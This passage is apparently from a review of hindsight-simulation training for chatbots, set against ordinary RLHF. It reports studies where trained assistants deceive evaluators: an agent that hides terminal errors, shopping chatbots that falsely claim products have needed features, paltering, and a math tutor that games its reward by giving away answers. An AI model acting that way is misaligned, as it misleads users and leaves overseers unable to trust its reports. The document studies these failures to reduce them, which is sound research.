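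Customers who buy nothing present a similar problem. In the study with human participants, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no television had 8K, the customer would leave with a utility of 0 and have no way to learn that C would have given them 1. Training a chatbot this way therefore discourages false promises more strongly than it discourages wrongly putting customers off a purchase.

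Oracle hindsight would catch both failures, but outside a simulation people rarely learn how the option they turned down would have gone.

### How far ahead the simulation must look

Every simulation must end at some point. Stopping early hardly matters when a user is choosing a television, because one step shows whether it has the right screen. But a career change may affect someone for decades, and an evaluator who sees only the first year could easily prefer the worse advice. Liang and colleagues prove two results about the error caused by stopping early.

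Lemma 1 compares two ways of behaving, or policies. Suppose we estimate the difference in utility between them by following the consequences for N steps and ignoring the rest. The estimate differs from the true difference by at most

ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst that any single step can be for the user. The proof needs only the sum of a geometric series. At each step that we ignore, the two policies can differ by at most r_max − r_min. The first ignored step has weight γ^(N+1), the next has γ^(N+2), and so on, and these weights add up to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

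Theorem 1 applies the same bound to feedback. It assumes an evaluator who sees N steps of two possible futures and tends to choose the better one, more reliably when the gap is large. Researchers call such a person "Boltzmann-rational," and the formula is the one that reward models use, with an added factor β for how reliable the evaluator is. If D is the true difference in utility, the probability that the evaluator prefers the first future lies between

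1 / (1 + e^(−β(D − ε))) and 1 / (1 + e^(−β(D + ε)))

As N grows, ε shrinks toward zero, and the feedback approaches what an evaluator who saw the whole future would give.

The table shows how quickly this happens when γ is 0.9, each step's value varies by at most 1, and β is 1. The last column assumes the first future is truly better by 2 points, so an evaluator who saw everything would prefer it 88% of the time.

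| Steps shown (N) | Largest possible error (ε) | Chance that the evaluator prefers the better future |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | between 0.1% and nearly 100% |
| 20 | about 1.1 | between 71% and 96% |
| 50 | about 0.05 | between 87.6% and 88.6% |

With no steps shown, the bound gives no useful guarantee, since two futures can never differ in value by more than 10 under these assumptions. Fifty steps are almost as good as seeing everything, but this depends heavily on how much the user cares about the distant future. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the possible error after 50 steps is still about 60, and it takes roughly 750 steps to bring it down to 0.05. A simulation of a career change would need many steps, or steps that each cover a long period.

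Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0 and see the theorem as support for using hindsight. That support is limited because a large bound means that an evaluator who sees no consequences could be badly wrong, but it doesn't prove that they are.

The theorem also doesn't address deception, the problem RLHS is meant to solve. The error ε depends only on γ, N and the range of values, so it is the same whether the assistant lies or tells the truth. The argument that hindsight discourages lying rests on the change from one definition of value to the other, which replaces the user's beliefs with the world model's probabilities.

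Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the N steps the evaluator sees are correct. It limits the error from cutting off the future, but not the error from predicting it wrongly. An evaluator who sees 50 steps of a mistaken simulation can be wrong by far more than 0.05, and extending the simulation to 100 steps would not help. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator values each outcome as the user would, which is plausible for a television's screen but much less so for a quarrel between siblings.

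### Hidden actions and unforeseen consequences

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already traced deceptive assistants to a different gap in what evaluators know. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, they considered evaluators who cannot see everything the assistant did. They proved that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce an assistant that makes its performance look better than it was, goes to unnecessary lengths to make an impression, or both.

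*When Your AIs Deceive You* illustrates both failures with an agent that carries out tasks in a user's terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so the user sees no errors even when the task has failed. If the evaluator thinks the agent is unlikely enough to hide errors, RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation" because the evaluator systematically overestimates the result.

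In the opposite failure, "overjustification," the agent learns to print a long log of its work every time, even though the user would rather not see it if the task has succeeded. It does this because an evaluator who is suspicious when no log appears may underrate a success.

In both theories, the evaluator judges by beliefs that the assistant can influence. Lang and colleagues focus on beliefs about what the assistant has done. Liang and colleagues focus on beliefs about what will happen to the user afterwards, and point out that the earlier theory counts utility only up to the end of the interaction.

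The two gaps can call for different remedies. An evaluator with a complete record of the terminal would find the hidden error without any simulation, but a complete record does not always help someone foresee consequences. Liang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for code to fit a curve to data. One program's curve passes through every point, and another's misses some slightly. Even after inspecting both programs, the evaluator will probably prefer the perfect fit, without realizing that it has matched the noise in the data and will predict new points badly. Running both programs on new data before asking for feedback would reveal the problem through real results, without relying on a language model's prediction.

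The television example falls between these cases. B either has 8K resolution or doesn't when the conversation ends, and the customer makes a mistake because they can't check. If the store published complete product data, the customer wouldn't need hindsight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and argue that RLHF can go wrong whenever evaluators are very uncertain, whether about the present or the future.

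Even so, they maintain that misprediction is the main cause in their experiments, because partial hindsight worked almost as well as oracle hindsight even though evaluators with partial hindsight still could not see everything. This argument is weak. Partial hindsight reveals whether the product has the required feature, which is the hidden fact that matters most to the customer's utility, so we would expect the two versions to perform similarly even if hidden information were the cause.

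The distinction matters in practice for an agent that works out of the user's sight, like the one in the terminal. To predict that a hidden error will cause trouble next week, a world model needs a record of what the agent actually did. If it receives only the output the user saw, with no visible errors, it is likely to predict that all will go well, and the evaluator will make the same mistake as the user despite the simulated hindsight.

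## What happened when models were trained on simulated hindsight?

Chatbots trained on simulated hindsight misled far fewer simulated customers than chatbots trained on immediate approval. People who shopped with a hindsight-trained chatbot also made better choices and stayed satisfied after learning how their purchases turned out. The training helped less with tasks other than shopping, and it barely changed sycophancy.

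### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. The models gave advice in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops, Japanese restaurants or data science courses.

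The restaurant and course scenarios followed the same format as the shopping ones, with eight features for each of the three options. For a Japanese restaurant, the features included the freshness of the fish and the chef's expertise. For a data science course, they included the instructor's background and the feedback policy. The researchers wrote a favorable, an unfavorable and an unspecified version of each feature, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible descriptions per category.

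The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of the three settings and tested the chatbots on 1,200 separate scenarios per setting. Llama-3.1-70B played the user in both RLHF and RLHS, so "RLHF" here means training on the immediate approval of a simulated person. The two versions used the same procedure except for the timing of the feedback, so the design isolates the effect of timing well.

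### Ratings and outcomes in the simulated shop

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shop. Ratings and true utility both run from −1 to 1. Liang and colleagues used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that also needs no reward model.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
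| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| SimPO | Immediate | 0.94 | −0.49 |
| SimPO | Partial hindsight | 0.37 | 0.16 |

A rating of 0.97 corresponds to 4.94 out of 5. The simulated customer was instructed to give five points only to chatbots that gave "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information," but it had no way to check accuracy.

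Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers made an unsuitable purchase. The share could be as high as 86% if all the other customers bought the best option. With partial hindsight, the average utility was 0.18, which means that at most 41% made an unsuitable purchase.

Hindsight training still left a lot of room for improvement. If the favorable, unfavorable and unspecified versions of a feature were equally likely, about 70% of scenarios would include at least one product listed as having the required feature. A chatbot that always led customers to the cheapest of these would average about 0.7. Some of the gap may come from customers who left without buying when a suitable product was available, which partial hindsight does little to discourage.

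Under immediate feedback, PPO did significantly more damage than DPO or SimPO. This is likely because PPO has the chatbot write new replies during training and scores them with the reward model, so the chatbot can keep finding replies that the reward model overrates. DPO and SimPO instead learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Partial hindsight brought all three methods to about the same utility.

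Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the shop, and also for restaurants and courses.

### What immediate approval taught the chatbot to say

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the chatbots trained on immediate approval. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

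The researchers took the cheapest product in each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of the chatbot's data. The product had the feature the customer needed in the first version and lacked it in the second, and the third version left out this information. They chose the cheapest product because it would please the customer most if it had the feature, which makes it the most tempting one to lie about. Another language model then classified what the chatbot had claimed. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

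| Chatbot's data about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the chatbot told a customer that a product had the feature, its data supported the claim about 73% of the time before training and only 39% after. Because the three versions were equally common, we would expect 33% from a chatbot that said yes to everything. After training, a customer could therefore learn little from hearing that a product had the feature.

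The chatbot might have lost track of the facts, or it might have stopped reporting them. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about each feature and used the probability it gave to the answer "true" as a measure of its belief, p. They recorded the claim that it made to the customer as y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false." Their Bullshit Index measures how weakly the two are connected:

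Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of claims that were "true." If a model makes each kind of claim half the time, σ is 0.3, and its average belief is 0.8 for what it affirms and 0.4 for what it denies, then r is about 0.67 and the index is 0.33. If those averages move to 0.65 and 0.55, the index rises to 0.83. A consistent liar would score near 0, as an honest model would, because its claims would also depend on its beliefs, but its r would be negative.

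RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. Multiple-choice answers are only a rough guide to what a model "believes," but the conclusion fits the experiment, since the chatbot's instructions always included the product data.

They also looked for four ways of misleading people: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers ("weasel words"), claims without evidence, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, an investment adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. All four became more common in the shop after RLHF, and paltering and unsupported claims increased the most.

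Paltering also became the most harmful of the four. The researchers estimated how much customers' true utility fell when each was present, holding the others fixed. For paltering, the drop grew from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after it. Some of this may reflect the situations in which the chatbot paltered, such as when nothing in stock was suitable. Paltering is still a good reason to judge advice by its outcome, because someone checking each sentence for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

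On 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, the same training raised each of the four behaviors by only about 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop. These labels are uncertain, because human raters agreed with one another little more than they would by chance. The AI judge matched the majority of raters in 70–90% of cases. *Machine Bullshit* explains what went wrong under immediate approval, but it did not test chatbots trained with hindsight.

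### The dishwasher that cost $180 too much

Liang and colleagues published one example in which a hindsight-trained chatbot also misled the customer. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see any prices. Dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) had adjustable racks, but the chatbot had no data on whether C ($584) did.

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback wrongly claimed that both A and C had adjustable racks and suggested C as the cheaper choice. The hindsight-trained chatbot avoided that mistake, but it told the customer that "the only option that meets your requirement is Option A." The customer bought A and paid $180 more than necessary.

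The chatbot's statement was false because B also met the requirement, so the researchers understate the problem when they describe it as withholding information. Partial hindsight did not discourage the false statement because the customer would never learn about B.

Showing the customer everything would help, but perhaps not by much. A's true utility is 770 / 950, or about 0.81, if C is unsuitable, while B's is 1. If customers compared stores using only these numbers and the Bradley–Terry formula, they would prefer the store that sold them B about 55% of the time. That is a much weaker signal than the 88% preference for an honest store over one that sells an unsuitable product. This may partly explain why oracle hindsight improved true utility only slightly in the simulation.

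### What happened with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 200 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They drew ten scenarios at random from the 1,200 test scenarios and assigned 20 people to each. Half the participants used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight.

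The study gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask the chatbot about that feature, ask about the price or make a decision. The chatbot's replies were prepared in advance. After deciding, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate is the share of buyers who returned it.

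| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback (RLHF) | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight (RLHS) | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

In this experiment, unlike the flattery experiments, the same people rated the same advice twice, before and after they learned the outcome. The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest RLHS chatbot. In the second ratings, the RLHF chatbot's score fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's did not change.

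Under the scoring rule, the paper's averages and standard deviations are only possible if 47–52% of the RLHF chatbot's customers bought something unsuitable, compared with 6–15% of the RLHS chatbot's customers. If only the misled buyers changed their rating of the RLHF chatbot, they lowered it by a little over two points. That is equivalent to about 3.3 points on a seven-point scale, close to the three-point drop assumed in the earlier calculation about flattery.

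The shopping study provides little evidence about how many people would find out that advice was bad or blame the assistant for it. Every buyer learned the result minutes after using a chatbot that was their only source of information about the hidden features. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, and no one spent their own money or had to live with the product. The study therefore shows how people respond when the outcome is obvious and responsibility is clear.

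The regret rates should be interpreted more cautiously than the ratings because only buyers could regret a purchase. An honest chatbot persuades fewer people to buy something unsuitable, so the two groups of buyers were less comparable than the full, randomly assigned groups.

The differences in hindsight ratings and true utility are very unlikely to be due to chance differences between participants (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each). But the hundred people who used each chatbot read prepared replies to only ten scenarios, so unrepresentative scenarios are a greater risk than unrepresentative people. The RLHS chatbot did better in most but not all of the scenarios. An earlier version of the paper reports that 80% of the RLHF chatbot's replies in these scenarios contained false claims, and none of the RLHS chatbot's did. Ten scenarios are too few to show that the RLHS chatbot never makes false claims.

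People who gave the RLHS chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better choices, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the RLHF chatbot. Immediate approval can evidently be informative when a chatbot is honest, but it stops being informative when developers most need it, after the chatbot has learned to make bad choices look good.

The near-tie in immediate ratings also complicates the case against RLHF. If participants had clearly preferred the deceptive chatbot at first, their ratings would have rewarded it for deception. But the average ratings differed by only 0.05 points, and with about 100 people per chatbot, the true difference could be up to about 0.3 points in either direction. The deceptive chatbot learned its behavior from simulated customers, and the study does not show that immediate ratings from these participants would have taught it the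 same thing.

### Beyond the task they were trained on

Liang and colleagues tested whether honesty learned from shopping tasks carried over to other questions. They took models trained only on shopping and ran them, without further training, on three existing sets of tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a given answer contains made-up information. TrustLLM covers several aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy and sycophancy.

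On TruthfulQA, where the model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, RLHS improved accuracy over the untrained model, while RLHF reduced it. The table shows the results on the other two benchmarks.

| Test | Before training | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
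| HaluEval, summaries (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, judging uses of private data (correlation) | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.664 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

On HaluEval, RLHF appears to have lowered accuracy more than RLHS raised it. RLHF brought the model down to roughly half of answers correct on two of the three tasks, about what guessing would get on yes-or-no questions. RLHS improved on the untrained model by one to four percentage points. HaluEval measures whether a model can recognize made-up information, and a model that recognizes it may still produce it.

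In the privacy test, the model judges whether uses of personal information are appropriate, such as a search website collecting social security numbers to prioritize results. The RLHS model scored higher than GPT-4 (0.634). It is hard to see why learning to describe televisions honestly would improve these judgments. The HaluEval and privacy results have no reported margins of error, so we can't tell how much of the smaller changes is noise.

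The sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. RLHS reduced the score by 0.018, less than 3% of its original value, and RLHF raised it by 0.015. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the RLHS model was still almost as sycophantic as the original model. Liang and colleagues claim "strong out-of-domain generalization" in the abstract of the final paper, but the sycophancy result does not support this.

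The training tasks may explain why the effect was so small. The simulated customers wanted a feature, and the chatbot could mislead them about whether a product had it. They had no opinions or plans for the chatbot to praise. The experiments therefore test hindsight much more thoroughly against false claims than against flattery. A training task about sycophancy would need users with a belief or a plan, and simulated outcomes in which some of those plans fail.

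The models, Meta's Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024), are also small and old by current standards. The experiments do not test whether hindsight comparisons would still help when combined with other training signals.

*Machine Bullshit* also tested some larger models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers varied only their instructions. When they asked the models to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, unsupported claims increased by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The shopping chatbots in the hindsight experiments had no such conflict because they were instructed only to help the customer, whereas a real shop might also want its chatbot to sell a more expensive product.

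## How far can simulated consequences be trusted?

In the shop, the store's own data determined most outcomes. For most other advice, a language model has to predict what will happen, and it will often be wrong. Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight removes the incentive to mislead even when the world model is inaccurate. This is true under certain conditions, but it concerns the assistant's incentives, not the accuracy of the predictions.

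### Errors that the assistant cannot influence

In the earlier television example, the store's data did not list B's resolution, and buying B instead of C made sense only if B had at least an 87% chance of being 8K. A chatbot can push a customer's confidence past 87% by saying that B is 8K. If a world model isn't given the conversation, its estimate doesn't change. Suppose it puts the chance at 60% when the truth is 10%. That estimate is far too high, but it is still below 87%, so the model ranks C above B and the chatbot gains nothing by lying about B.

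To put this generally, let u(a) be the true value to the user of an action a, and let the simulator value it at u(a) + e(a), where e(a) is the simulator's error. If the simulator never sees the conversation, the error depends on the action but not on what the assistant said to bring it about. Two answers that lead to the same action then produce the same simulated outcome. An answer that moves the user from a good action a to a worse action a′ gets a better simulated outcome only if

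e(a′) − e(a) > u(a) − u(a′)

A simulator ranks a worse action above a better one only if it overrates the worse action, relative to the better one, by more than the real difference in value between them. Small errors therefore can't reverse the ranking of options that differ greatly in value. They can reverse the ranking of options that are close in value, but the user then loses less than the size of the error.

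Large errors remain a problem, as in the earlier case of a world model that assumes every unlisted resolution is 8K. The assistant can learn to exploit such errors when they follow a pattern. Errors that are equally likely to favor any product mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a world model that consistently overrated cheap products would teach the assistant to recommend them.

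Liang and colleagues tested a less accurate world model by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, which is a tenth of the size. With PPO, average true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 for immediate approval. Given the reported uncertainties (about ±0.04 and ±0.03), the gap between the two world models could be due to chance. Satisfaction ratings were slightly higher with the small world model (0.49 against 0.41) even though utility was slightly lower, which is what we would expect if the small model let more overselling through.

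This was an easy test for a weak world model. Predicting whether a purchased television has 8K resolution mostly requires looking it up, which a small model can do nearly as well as a large one.

### When the simulator reads the assistant's words

In a shop, the conversation is easy to keep from the simulator, which needs only the purchase and the product data. But the misled customer in the television example said they chose B for its 8K resolution, and a developer who gave the simulator that explanation would also pass on the chatbot's false claim.

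To predict the consequences of personal advice, a simulator needs information about the user's job, savings or family, and the conversation is often the only source. A developer could give the simulator only the user's messages, but users repeat what the assistant has told them, so the assistant's claims could still reach the simulator.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a simulator that reads the assistant's answer directly. A language model takes a user's request and a draft answer and lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those, until it reaches a set depth or every new event is unlikely. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and whether it would occur within days, months or years. The system then picks the most likely and severe events and identifies groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners.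 It writes feedback from each group's point of view, which the assistant uses to revise its answer.

Running this process for every user would be slow, so the researchers also trained the assistant with DPO to prefer the revised answers, using about 12,000 prompts.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers on three existing safety tests. When a 13-billion-parameter open model revised its answers this way, without retraining, it won 95%, 83% and 61% of comparisons against a version that only reasoned step by step. The model was an "uncensored" variant, so it had plenty of room to improve. The weakest result came from a test that hides harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Sun and colleagues think the stories kept the simulator from projecting the consequences accurately.

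In that test, the user wrote the misleading text. But the assistant writes part of what this simulator reads, so it could learn to describe its advice in ways that make the projected events look harmless. The risk is lower when the assistant learns from a fixed set of revised answers, as it did here, than when training repeatedly rewards it for simulated outcomes.

To check the predictions against history, the researchers used the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They wrote a request, without names or dates, from an engineer who wanted a car's software to detect emissions tests and adjust the engine to pass them. The first answer explained how to do it. The simulator then predicted a legal investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised strongly against the plan. However, the model's training data very likely included accounts of the scandal, so the model may have reproduced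 known events rather than predicted them.

Sun and colleagues also classified the errors they found in the predicted chains of events. Causal inconsistencies made up 71.6% of the errors, and factual errors only 1.4%. These shares don't measure how often a chain goes wrong, but they suggest that the weak point is working out what causes what, which is the main thing a simulation of consequences has to get right.

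In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) measured what a simulated student could do after a lesson instead of predicting events. One small language model tutored another on a math problem for up to 16 turns. The student model then attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of attempts that matched the known solution.

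The student model reads the conversation before answering, so the tutor can raise its reward by writing the solution into the conversation. To discourage this, AI judges checked whether the tutor gave away the answer or was otherwise unhelpful. If any judge objected, the researchers subtracted a penalty, λ, from the reward. The table shows results on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
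|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor mostly learned to hand over the answer. The simulation correctly recorded that the student solved the problem, but that was the wrong outcome to measure. The Turkish high-school students showed the same gap between practice and exam. A better simulation would test the student later on a new problem without the conversation, but a language model playing the student retains nothing from the conversation once it is removed from the prompt. The researchers instead added a judgment of the conversation itself, so the delayed signal still had to be supplemented with an immediate one.

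### When the simulator has the same blind spots

Suppose the assistant and the world model both treat a useless remedy as a cure for an infection. The assistant recommends it, the world model predicts a recovery, and the evaluator approves. Training would then make this harmful advice more common, even though the world model never received the conversation and the assistant had no incentive to mislead anyone. Using a different model as the simulator helps only if that model doesn't share the mistake, and models that learned from much of the same text may well share it.

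Sometimes a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 455 pairs of images and innocent-sounding questions, where the danger comes from answering the question in the setting the image shows. GPT-5.1 failed to recognize the danger in 34.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 29.7%. Rewriting the questions to state a harmful purpose cut GPT-5.1's failure rate to 1.5%. Keeping the original questions but supplying a safety policy for the relevant type of danger cut it to 7.7%.

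These failure rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers selected cases that leading models had failed. The policies also specified what kind of danger to look for. Still, the improvement suggests that the models often could work out the consequences but didn't by default. This supports using the assistant's own model for hindsight simulation, since asking it directly what would happen next may bring out knowledge it did not use when it answered.

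Wen and colleagues then trained models to use this knowledge without the policy. Their method compares the probability of each word in an answer with and without the policy in the prompt, and gives more of the reward to the words that the policy makes more likely. Scores for the outcome of the whole answer determine the total reward. After training, one small model failed to recognize the danger in 5.7% of cases, down from 67.5%, and another in 7.3%, down from 82.6%. But because the standard for a good answer came from the models' own reasoning about danger, not from records of real accidents, this kind of training can teach a model to apply what it knows but can't correct its false beliefs.

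### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

The model that plays the user can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios from the training set. In each scenario, 30 people dealt with two stores' chatbots, decided what to buy and picked the better store. The model picked the same store as the majority in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's in 95% of cases.

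With only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match all ten about one time in twenty. Majority voting also treats a 16–14 split the same as a unanimous choice. The comparison tested the simulated customer's decisions and preferences, not the world model's predictions about what would happen.

Larger comparisons in other settings have found substantial differences between simulated users and people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with the same customer-service assistant and 31 language models as customers. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its conversation style, its ratings of the assistant and the assistant's success rate matched the results with people. The best simulator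 scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, while 1% of GPT-4o's were short and 49% were polite. Simulators tended to give all the details at once, and when something went wrong they tended to try another approach, whereas a real customer might complain. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

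As a simulator, GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant's human-likeness and overall quality higher than people did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Training on comparisons protects against some of this bias, because adding a point to every rating doesn't change which store is preferred. It doesn't help when the simulator overlooks mistakes, because an assistant that avoids them then gets too little credit.

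Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by describing realistic behavior in a simulator's instructions. On 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Their participants were also role-playing, so the human baseline only approximates real customers.

Simulations also imitate some people less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant trained on simulated reactions could therefore serve these users worse without the developer noticing. Changing the model that played the user also shifted the assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

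In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences affect the trained assistant. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

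In a study of 283 people writing blog posts, stories or personal statements, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, giving the role-playing model a variety of personalities helped but didn't close the gap, and using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain.

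Liang and colleagues used a role-playing customer, and people still made better choices with the resulting chatbot, perhaps because of the type of task. On the benchmark, Suh and colleagues found that the realistic simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing and no significant advantage in math or coding, where answers are right or wrong. Choosing a television with a required feature is closer to math than to creative writing. The human study's format also gave shoppers little chance to be vague, impatient or confused in ways the simulated customer was not.

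More capable models have not solved the problem of making simulated users sound natural. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when instructed to act as a user, passed their naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations. They trained a simulator to fool a detector that they kept updating, and 46.2% of its conversations were both natural and faithful to the assigned task, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, from Suh and colleagues. The test was lenient, since a conversation counted as natural if it fooled any one of three detectors.

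Advice often depends on the particular person, and individuals are even harder to simulate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gave models a person's earlier messages and asked for that person's next reply. GPT-5 did little better than a model with 8 billion parameters that had not been trained for the task. The researchers then trained the smaller model to write replies that a judge would mistake for the real person's. Human participants picked its chat replies over the genuine ones 57% of the time. But on a different set of conversations, its replies scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to what the person had written. A simulator can therefore sound like someone without predicting what they will say, and predicting what they will do over the following year is harder.

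### Advice about leaving a partner

If a user asks whether to leave their partner, the simulator would have to predict how the partner will react, where each of them will live, what will happen to their money and children, and how the user will feel about it years later. Its only evidence is the user's account of the relationship. If the assistant has spent several turns agreeing with the user, that account may have become more one-sided.

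The user's values add more uncertainty, because two people can go through the same separation and judge it differently. Liang and colleagues suggest tailoring simulated outcomes to each user's preferences and risk tolerance, and they acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long, multi-stage processes.

A consistent error would also affect many more people than it would in the shop. If the simulator overrated leaving by the same amount for everyone, then by the inequality above, training would favor advising users to leave whenever they would be better off staying by less than that amount. We don't know which direction the error would take. A model learns about breakups from what people have written about them, and the people who write about leaving a partner may not be typical of those who leave.

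Liang and colleagues expect hindsight simulation to improve as world models become more powerful. That is plausible for events with a lot of data, such as whether a device will fail. But Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate people more realistically.

In the shop, a developer can also catch mistakes by comparing a prediction with the product that arrives. Checks like this are imperfect even in customer service. In the tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, an automatic check compared the final database with the expected result, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. For a separation, there is no database to compare with. A developer can find out whether the simulator's predictions are biased only by going back to people who faced the same decision, asking what happened, and comparing their answers with the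 predictions.

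## How are later judgments collected from real users?

A conversation with an assistant usually ends before the user acts on the advice, and the developer rarely sees what the user does next. To get a delayed judgment, someone has to guess when the user will have something to report, contact them then, and remind them of advice they may have partly forgotten. Researchers, clinics and video platforms have all found ways to collect delayed judgments, but response rates vary widely, as does what can be learned from the answers.

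### Waiting for a sign that the user has acted

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes BITE, a Chrome browser extension designed to survey users just after they have acted. A language model sorts each conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into topics. If the topic is one of nine that often lead to a decision, such as shopping, travel, homework or relationships, a pop-up asks the user to rate the response from 1 to 5 on six questions, including "To what extent do you trust the advice or data given?" Users can ignore the pop-up.

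The extension then monitors the user's Gmail. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT where to go on holiday and later open a booking confirmation. If the email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, a second pop-up shows the original question and answer. It asks whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether the user would now rate it differently.

BITE uses a crude method to match emails to conversations. It divides the number of different words that appear in both by the number that appear in either, and prompts the user for a second rating if the result is above 0.5. An email with 100 different words can never match a conversation with 400, because the result would be at most 0.25 even if the conversation contained every word in the email. BITE will therefore tend to miss short confirmations that follow long conversations. It also misses anything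 people do in person or on their phones.

To interpret a changed rating, the researchers also want to know what the user looked at in between. BITE records visited sites, page titles and times on the user's own computer. The second pop-up asks permission to share only the records of relevant sites visited between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight people who tried BITE wanted finer control, such as approving pages one by one. The conversations themselves are less clearly protected. The paper describes the model that reads them as running locally, but it has 70 billion parameters, which is too large for most personal computers.

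### What eight people changed their minds about

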